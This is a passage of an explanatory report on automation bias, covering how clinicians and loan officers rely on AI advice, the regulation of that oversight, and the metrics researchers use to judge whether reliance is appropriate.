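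Some of the metrics are also hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers change 2% of an AI's outputs. The AI might be wrong 2% of the time, with reviewers who catch every mistake, or it might be wrong 10% of the time, with reviewers who catch only a fifth of its mistakes (10% × 20% = 2%). The second system is much more dangerous, but it has the same correction rate. A hospital could tell the two apart by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. None of the 16 metrics directly measures what happened to the patients, which a hospital would also want to know before it reduced supervision.

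### The current rules in Europe and the United States

Few regulators set numerical tests like Utah's. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that form part of medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article also specifically requires that they can remain aware of automation bias.

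People who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it, and Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong recommendations overseers may accept. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

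In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, so the FDA regulates those that look for aneurysms or breast cancer. The agency's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, relaxed its approach to programs that offer a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for these programs if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the exemption's other conditions.

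The exemption thus leaves the judgement to the doctor, assuming that a doctor who can check the reasoning can spot a bad recommendation. This is close to the view that users judge well if they get the right evidence, and it has the same weakness, because a doctor who could check the reasoning may not have time to. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) points out that Utah can't waive the FDA's rules. A state pilot therefore adds to federal regulation rather than replacing it.

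On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for US banks on testing their models. The new guidance, called SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), asks banks to adjust their precautions to their size and to the risks of each model. It covers testing a model before use, checking its predictions against outcomes, monitoring it and validating products from outside vendors, according to the summary in *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

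The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG (2026) notes. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A statistical model that predicts defaults would therefore fall under the guidance, but a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision would not. The agencies said they would ask for information on banks' use of such systems. Until they issue further guidance, each bank has to decide for itself how to test a language model and when to trust it with more responsibility.

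Utah has a numerical test for an AI that prescribes acne cream, while US banking regulators have none for an AI that helps decide who gets a loan. A single number wouldn't suit every bank, but a bank could set its own stages. It could start by recording the AI's recommendations without showing them to loan officers, then show them to some officers and compare the results before going further.

### Whether liability rewards deference

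Doctors also have to consider how a court would judge their decision. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed either a bleed that caused brain damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, mock jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed the problem.

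A radiologist who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit seems to be safer agreeing with the AI. The kinds of cases that reach court add to this pressure. If an AI marks 100 spots, five of which are dangerous, a radiologist who follows up all of them orders 95 unnecessary examinations. A colleague with good judgement dismisses 60 and is wrong about one. This spares 59 patients an unnecessary examination, but none of them will testify in the colleague's favour. The one patient who was harmed may sue, and the jury would then learn that the AI had correctly marked the spot.

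Deferring to the AI can still be better for patients when missing a danger is much worse than doing many unnecessary examinations. Liability distorts the decision when a doctor orders a risky or expensive follow-up mainly for legal protection. The two Munich radiologists described this kind of pressure when they said they felt compelled to follow up marks they doubted.

However, the experiments also suggest that jurors don't simply want doctors to follow the AI, because fewer ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. In a related experiment of March 2026, the same research group, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, asked 282 people to judge a radiologist's conduct. About 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors gave some credit for a careful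 process even when it led to the wrong answer. But a majority still found a breach after two readings, and a second reading takes time that radiologists may not have.

These results come from people judging invented cases, and Bettelheim notes that there are few real precedents. The cases involved missed diseases, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice and gave a patient a harmful treatment. Liability might favour scepticism in that situation. The results also can't be applied to loan officers, whose mistakes lead to different kinds of claims.

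Staged testing could reduce the pressure on radiologists to defer to AI. A hospital that has tested a program on its own patients knows how often the program's marks are false, the kind of information that made jurors more lenient. The hospital could also set a rule for when a radiologist may dismiss a mark and when a second reading is necessary. A radiologist who had followed the rule could then cite it to a jury in addition to giving their own opinion.

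With less supervision, a physician could also be named on a harmful prescription without having had any chance to reject it. Every prescription from Nolla's AI carries a licensed physician's name, but in the final stage physicians may look at as few as 10% of them. Utah's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm from these prescriptions in its terms of service, and the state requires it to carry insurance or insure itself. These rules make it more likely that an injured patient can get compensation, but they don't settle how much of the blame would fall on the physician. Research that Bettelheim cites found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

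## How to measure whether reliance was appropriate

A hospital or bank that tests an AI system with its own staff has to decide what counts as a good result, because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same staff. Suppose a loan officer and a credit model each predict whether 100 past borrowers repaid. Both are right on 60, only the model is right on 20, only the officer is right on 10, and neither is right on 10. Working alone, the officer is right on 70 and the model on 80.

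The officer then sees the model's predictions and may change any answer. When the officer was wrong and the model is right, the officer switches 60% of the time. When the officer was right and the model is wrong, the officer keeps the right answer 60% of the time. If the officer never changes an answer that the model agrees with, the final score is 78:

60 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 78

With the AI's advice, the officer scored eight points higher than without it, but two points lower than the AI alone. Someone could cite the gain to argue for leaving the judgement to users, or the shortfall to argue for letting the AI decide.

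It is also unclear whether the officer follows the model too much or too little. The officer's final answers repeat 14 of the model's 20 mistakes, which looks like serious over-reliance, but the officer had already made 10 of those mistakes alone. The officer and the model initially disagreed about 30 borrowers. The model was right about 20 of them, but the officer sided with it on only 16, which looks like under-reliance.

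### Trust questionnaires

The easiest method is to ask people how much they trust or rely on a system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to such questions and how often they followed an AI's advice, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation also doesn't show whether people should have followed the advice.

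Two questionnaires about trust may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared a scale adapted to Lee and See's theory with one that other researchers had developed from data, which treats trust and distrust as separate factors. As the title indicates, the two scales measured different constructs. If an explanation increases trust in one experiment but not in another, the difference could be due to the questionnaires.

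### Agreement, switching and final accuracy

Measures of behaviour avoid these problems but have others. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for four of them, which produce these results for the loan officer:

| Measure | What it counts | The officer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 86 of 100 (86%) |
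| Switching rate | Answers changed to match the AI's, out of all initial disagreements | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers, out of all answers | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers, out of all initial disagreements | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The agreement rate exaggerates the model's influence, because an officer who ignored the model would still agree with it on 70 borrowers. It is also a poor measure of decision quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate.

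The switching rate leaves out the 70 borrowers on whom the officer and the model already agreed, but it counts every switch equally. Of the officer's 16 switches, 12 corrected a mistake and four replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Final accuracy is probably what the bank cares about most, but officers who respond to advice very differently can have the same score. An officer who followed 90% of the right advice and never resisted wrong advice would also get 78. So would one who resisted all the wrong advice but followed only 40% of the right advice. The bank would need to make the first officer more sceptical of the model and the second less so, but it couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

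If an AI is usually right, a score that combines cases of right and wrong advice will also tend to rise when people simply follow the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

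### The two rates of Schemmer and colleagues

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore measure the response to right and wrong advice separately. They consider only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

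relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The loan officer scores 12/20 on relative AI reliance and 6/10 on relative self-reliance, or 0.6 on both. To do better than the model alone, the officer has to gain more by resisting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. Here the gain is 6 and the loss is 8:

0.6 × 10 < 0.4 × 20

If both rates rose to 0.7, the gain would be 7, the loss 6 and the final score 81. The officer could also beat the model without improving if the model's advantage were smaller. If the officer and the model were each right on 15 of the 30 disagreements, each would score 75 alone. With both rates at 0.6, the officer would still finish with 78, which is higher than either score alone. The rates describe how someone responds to advice, but whether that response is good enough depends on the AI and the cases.

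Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 199 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without these highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, not a significant difference.

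The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would follow 30% of the right advice and resist 70% of the wrong advice, which is almost exactly what the group without highlights did. On yes-or-no questions, these two rates add up to about 100% for a person who can't tell right advice from wrong, so a high value for one of them means little by itself. The sum was 101% without highlights and 108% with them, which suggests that even people who saw the highlights were only slightly able to tell the difference. For the loan officer, the sum is 120%.

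The choice of measure also affects whether the highlights seem to have worked. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the group without highlights (53.9%) and the group with them (56.3%). But the change in accuracy after advice did differ significantly, with a fall of 1.6 percentage points without highlights and a rise of 2.5 points with them.

An accurate AI also gives people few chances to resist wrong advice. The loan officer's relative self-reliance was 6 out of 10, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. To get enough mistakes to study, Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that their AI, which was normally 86% accurate, was wrong on half of them. However, this gave participants a much worse adviser than they would have in practice.

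Both rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses, require people to give a first answer before they see the advice. A bank whose officers read the model's report before they meet the applicant has no first answers. It could collect them during a trial, but Schemmer and colleagues warn that committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it. They suggest estimating the first answer from decisions people made without AI, although this is only an approximation.

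### Separating how often people follow the AI from when they follow it

The two rates still depend on how each decision turned out. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of patients with a certain kind of scan and a doctor is right about 60%. If the doctor follows the AI and it turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though the AI was more likely to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual standard outcome-graded reliance and contrasts it with strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right.

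Guo and colleagues turn the second standard into a measure. Their benchmark is the perfectly rational person from their definition of over-reliance. They define reliance loss as the points people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss as those lost by following it on the wrong cases.

The loan officer's results can be broken down this way if we assume that a rational decision-maker could always tell who was right when the officer and the model disagreed. That person would follow the model on 20 of the 30 disagreements and score 90. The officer followed it on only 16. A rational person limited to 16 would use them all on cases where the model was right, and would score 86. The officer scored 78, so the losses are:

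reliance loss = 90 − 86 = 4

discrimination loss = 86 − 78 = 8

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two predictions could add to the better one alone. Here that is 90 − 80 = 10 points, so the losses become 0.4 and 0.8. They measure losses in points rather than by how far someone's rate of following the AI is from the ideal, because that rate sometimes hardly affects the score. For example, if a doctor and an AI were equally bad at predicting something, the doctor would do no worse by always following the AI than by never following it.

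The score of 90 is a generous benchmark, since the information available might not reveal whether the loan officer or the model is right in every case. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit, and also estimate a lower one by grouping similar cases. The officer's judgement falls far short of the 90 benchmark. The officer overruled the model on 14 borrowers, and the model was right on eight of them. Unless the officer gets better at spotting the model's mistakes, the best policy is to follow it every time and score 80.

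Guo and colleagues also used their method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance much less than misjudging which questions to follow it on. A way to identify the AI's mistakes would therefore have helped more than a general warning to trust it less.

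Another of the experiments, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, also used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of their answers would barely have beaten the AI alone. If a team fails to beat the AI in such an experiment, we learn little about how well people use advice.

In the third study, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's immediately. The two groups were similarly accurate. Those who predicted first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at recognizing when to follow it. Asking people for their own answer first can therefore change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

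The framework works only when outcomes are known and people have agreed on how to value each one, for example how many unnecessary examinations are worth accepting to find one more aneurysm. It also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a loan officer who responds to a disagreement by offering a smaller loan.

### What researchers measure in practice

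Researchers have not settled on one method. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed compare final decisions with the AI's advice, without measuring whether the advice changed those decisions. Another 10 use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two use an approach that Federico Cabitza and colleagues developed, which measures whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

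These approaches can classify the same decision differently. Suppose a doctor and an AI both make the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor doesn't change it. The traditional approach counts this as over-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues exclude it, and Cabitza's approach counts it as harmful reliance. In the lending example, the choice of definition changes the rate of over-reliance from 70% (14 of 20) to 40% (4 of 10).

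Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance directly. Ten reported relative AI reliance, which partly overlaps with under-reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field pays too little attention to under-reliance. Researchers who measure only over-reliance could recommend making people more sceptical without noticing how much good advice those people then reject.

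Twenty of the experiments used mostly lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the experiments examined isolated decisions with a fixed right answer, so they provide little guidance on how reliance develops over months or how people rely on language models whose answers are partly right. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement across the field is probably cruder than these figures suggest.

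### Whether trust is the wrong target

Some critics think researchers should pay less attention to trust. Matthew Bolton, who works on human factors engineering, called his essay *Trust is Not a Virtue*. More trust is not an achievement in itself. In the hotel review experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its right advice but less likely to resist its wrong advice. A developer who reported only that users' trust had risen would be counting both effects as a success.

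Benk and Sokol go further and argue that asking whether trust is well calibrated is too narrow, because following an adviser is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can also use a fixed rule, move in small steps or put off the decision. A lender unsure about a new business could make a small loan and see whether the owner repays it. Experiments that only let people accept or reject a prediction can't show whether they would have found such an option.

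Benk and Sokol argue that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when someone has already settled what the options are and how to value the outcomes. In their view, AI could help people choose a strategy or work out their goals, as well as choose between given options. But it may also change what people want, and then there is no fixed standard for judging its advice.

This is a good criticism of how researchers design experiments, but a less persuasive reason to stop measuring reliance. Many decisions in hospitals and banks have agreed options, and a radiologist who accepts a false mark from the software has made a mistake, even if the software could have helped in other ways. Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that judging a decision by its process is hard, because people find it absurd to call a choice successful when it ended in an injury.

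Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest looking at how well a person and a machine combine the information each has. For example, software in an emergency department might use a patient's health data to predict what care they need, while the staff know that the patient will also need an interpreter. Schrills and Franke have not yet established how to measure this reliably. They intend their model to complement theories of trust.

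Researchers also have good reasons to keep asking people about trust. Before people start using a system, there are no decisions to score, and a patient who never opens an app has no switching rate. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, which is true of most medical and financial AI. Trust also predicted mistakes in *Adjust for Trust*, where doctors accepted wrong diagnoses about three times as often when their trust was high.

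Attitudes may also be related to how carefully people check an AI's work. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so it isn't clear whether low trust leads people to check the evidence or checking lowers their trust. The hotel review experiment leaves the same question open because it asked about trust only after people had finished the task. Still, if doctors' trust rose sharply, a hospital could find out whether they were checking the program's work less often.

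## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

A doctor who checks an AI's work less often may miss its mistakes. Researchers usually study this by giving doctors some advice known to be wrong and recording whether the doctors follow it. In most of these experiments, wrong advice leads even experienced doctors to make mistakes. It is harder to tell how many of those mistakes the AI caused, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it.

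### Radiologists reading mammograms

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen its suggestions themselves. The radiologists had to put each mammogram into a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The system's suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the right category this often:

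| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists were much more accurate than inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but experience made almost no difference when it was right. Even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a scan look more suspicious than it was, which can lead to unnecessary examinations.

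These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, without a baseline of no advice. They show that the suggestions had a strong influence, but not how much of the gap is harm from wrong advice. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own. Wrong advice then lowered their score by 40 percentage points, and right advice raised it by 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong advice lowered their score by 20 points and right advice raised it by 40.

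*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using AI. The test set contained far more AI errors than a normal screening day would, so the drop in sensitivity may be a different size in practice.

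The AI's error in this study was to leave a cancer unmarked, and the readers seem to have taken that as a sign that the scan was clear. This kind of mistake is probably harder to catch than a false mark. A radiologist can look at a marked vessel loop and dismiss it, but can find an unmarked cancer only by searching the whole scan as carefully as they would without AI.

### Learning from what happens to patients

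Doctors might catch more mistakes if they could see how their patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. They decided whether to give each patient a new drug, then learned whether that patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

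In the first experiment, the drug raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70% in both groups. The 105 physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. As a result, about seven of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients did not recover but would have with the drug, compared with about two of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for "low sensitivity" patients. The correct rating was 50 for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

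These physicians also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the midpoint. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who gave higher ratings to follow the labels more closely, but found no such link. The labels influenced even physicians who thought the AI was unreliable.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating was zero. The researchers did not ask these physicians how reliable the AI was.

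The physicians didn't learn more partly because the labels affected the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 14 of the others would have recovered. A physician who remembered only that more "highly sensitive" patients than others had recovered would have thought the labels were right, when the difference arose because the physician had followed them.

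The right comparison is between the shares of treated patients who recovered, which were the same on average. But with so few patients, even a physician who kept perfect count would have seen a gap of at least 14 percentage points about a third of the time by chance. Physicians could therefore reasonably keep some faith in the labels, especially if they assumed someone had already tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to such a system can make sense when the disease and treatment are both unfamiliar.

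The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, and still thought the drug worked. But people often make this mistake without AI when most patients get better anyway. Neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels or who saw labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that were not attributed to an AI. The results may therefore reflect how people treat any official-looking classification more than they reflect trust in AI.

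### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a mammography program, which marks a spot or suggests a category, a language model can argue fluently for the wrong diagnosis. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial to see whether physicians would accept such arguments. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

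*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who got error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, physicians scored about 28 points lower on each of those. Physicians who got flawed advice also preferred the right diagnosis in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, although nobody required them to.

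So the course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with. The trial also had no group without AI, so, as with the mammograms, part of the gap may come from good advice improving their performance rather than bad advice worsening it.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way around this problem. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but a random process determined whether the doctor could see them. The researchers could then count how often doctors agreed with a suggestion they had never seen. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's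 suggestion this often:

| The AI's suggestion | Doctor could see it | Doctor couldn't see it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |

When doctors could see the AI's wrong suggestions, they made the same mistakes in 57% of cases. They also did so in 40% of cases when the suggestions were hidden, probably because the same symptoms misled both them and the AI. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 57%. It was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in shared mistakes to an increase of 37 points.

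Seeing a suggestion moved the doctors towards it about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so there is no sign in these figures that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They still benefited from the assistant, because it was right more often than wrong. The share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was right rose from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment, though consultations took about 11% longer.

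The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of the cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 7.7 points. The doctors who did worst without the assistant also gained the most from it. This pattern is plausible, since a doctor who already has the right answer can only lose by changing it. But Cusacovich and colleagues used the unassisted results to decide which cases were hard and which doctors were weak. A case that doctors got wrong by bad luck would have counted as hard, and results with the AI would then have looked better even if the AI had done nothing. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

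### Doctors who reject right advice

Doctors can also fail to use advice that would have helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference sources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

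The physicians left much of the model's ability unused, but this doesn't prove that they rejected right answers, because they may have asked poor questions and never seen those answers. Goh and colleagues also suggest that physicians dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure how often either happened. *Adjust for Trust* gives more direct evidence. Its doctors all saw the AI's diagnosis, and they still often rejected it when it was right and differed from their own.

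One proposed remedy is to let doctors see what an AI did to reach its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI systems on 315 cases that combined text and medical images. The systems were OpenAI's o3 model with tools such as literature search and image analysis, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. Physicians could see how the first system used its tools. Three physicians, who did not know which system was which, ranked the three answers to each case by how willing they would be to adopt them. They also compared the reasoning of the two o3 systems, and preferred the one with tools in 84% of cases.

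Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if, and only if, a physician ranked it first. By this measure, physicians trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers from o3 with tools and 27.4% of those from o3 without tools. The difference was much larger for right answers: physicians failed to trust 4.6% of them with tools and 52.9% without.

These numbers are hard to interpret because physicians had to rank the three answers to each case without ties. If all three are wrong, one still has to come first, and that counts as over-reliance. If two are right, at least one has to come second or third, and that counts as rejecting right advice. Many of the right answers from o3 without tools that physicians "rejected" may have come second to the same answer from o3 with tools. The physicians also never made their own diagnosis, so the study measures which answer they preferred, not whether they would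 have changed their minds.

Encouragingly, the study's physicians ranked the answer from o3 with tools first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. They could therefore often recognize a better answer when they saw it next to two others. This is easier than judging a single answer, and three physicians are too few to represent the profession. The test was also hard for the AI, which was right in only 34.9% of cases.

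### A trial with real patients

The experiments so far used invented patients, old scans or exam questions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds first talked to a chatbot, which took their medical history and sent the specialist a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The rest went straight to the specialist.

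To find out whether specialists would copy the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers compared the notes that specialists wrote about the two sets of patients. A classification program was barely better than chance at identifying notes from consultations with a chatbot report. The researchers also found no significant differences in what specialists wrote about history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot by themselves.

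This is the best evidence that doctors in daily work may not simply adopt what an AI tells them. But it doesn't show that they notice the AI's mistakes, because there were few disagreements in which they could have. When Tao and colleagues compared a sample of the chatbot's reports with the specialists' notes, the two disagreed in only 2.8 to 5.7% of cases, depending on the topic. They agreed in about two-thirds of cases, and in the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. If a chatbot usually reaches the same diagnosis as the doctor, a doctor who copies it will write much the same notes as one who thinks independently.

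The specialists also spent an average of only 15 seconds reading each report. Some may have ignored the chatbot's diagnosis, in which case its mistakes could not have misled them. Yet 72 of the 111 rated the chatbot useful for their decisions, and most of those particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions. To find out how specialists respond to mistakes, researchers would have to examine the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

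Some evidence comes from older technology. Many electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, also print an automatic diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of cases in which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians corrected most of these errors, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

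### Whether the error rates are realistic

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the false suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 out of 40, far exceed the error rate of systems in clinical use. This matters a great deal for the overall harm. At a 30% error rate, the inexperienced radiologists would rate 61.7% of mammograms correctly:

0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8% = 61.7%

If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists responded to each suggestion in the same way, they would rate 76.7% of cases correctly. The gap between them and the very experienced radiologists would shrink from about 10 percentage points to 4.

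But radiologists might not respond the same way if mistakes were rarer. They have good reason to keep checking when they see a mistake in every third or fourth case, but may stop if they see one only in every 20. Trust usually rises with a system's reliability, and the doctors in *Adjust for Trust* accepted far more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. A more accurate AI could therefore cause fewer mistakes overall while doctors missed a larger share of its errors. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

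An AI's overall error rate can also be much lower than its error rate among patients who have the disease. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 women, six of whom have breast cancer, and its only mistake is to miss one of the six. Its error rate is 0.1% across all the women but 17% among those with cancer. An experiment with many missed cancers is unlike normal practice, but it may still show what happens to a woman whose cancer the AI misses.

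Some systems in hospitals have also been much less accurate than the experiments assume. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to judge how well the model worked overall.

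The other artificial features of these experiments could bias the results in either direction. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the readings in the mammography experiment had no clinical consequences, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would with a real patient. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, raises the same concern about its own web-based test and adds that such tests leave out the conversations in which colleagues question each other's conclusions. In a hospital, a doctor may also know facts about the patient that expose a wrong suggestion. On the other hand, a busy doctor has less time to check than a study volunteer. These experiments are therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

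### Loss of skill

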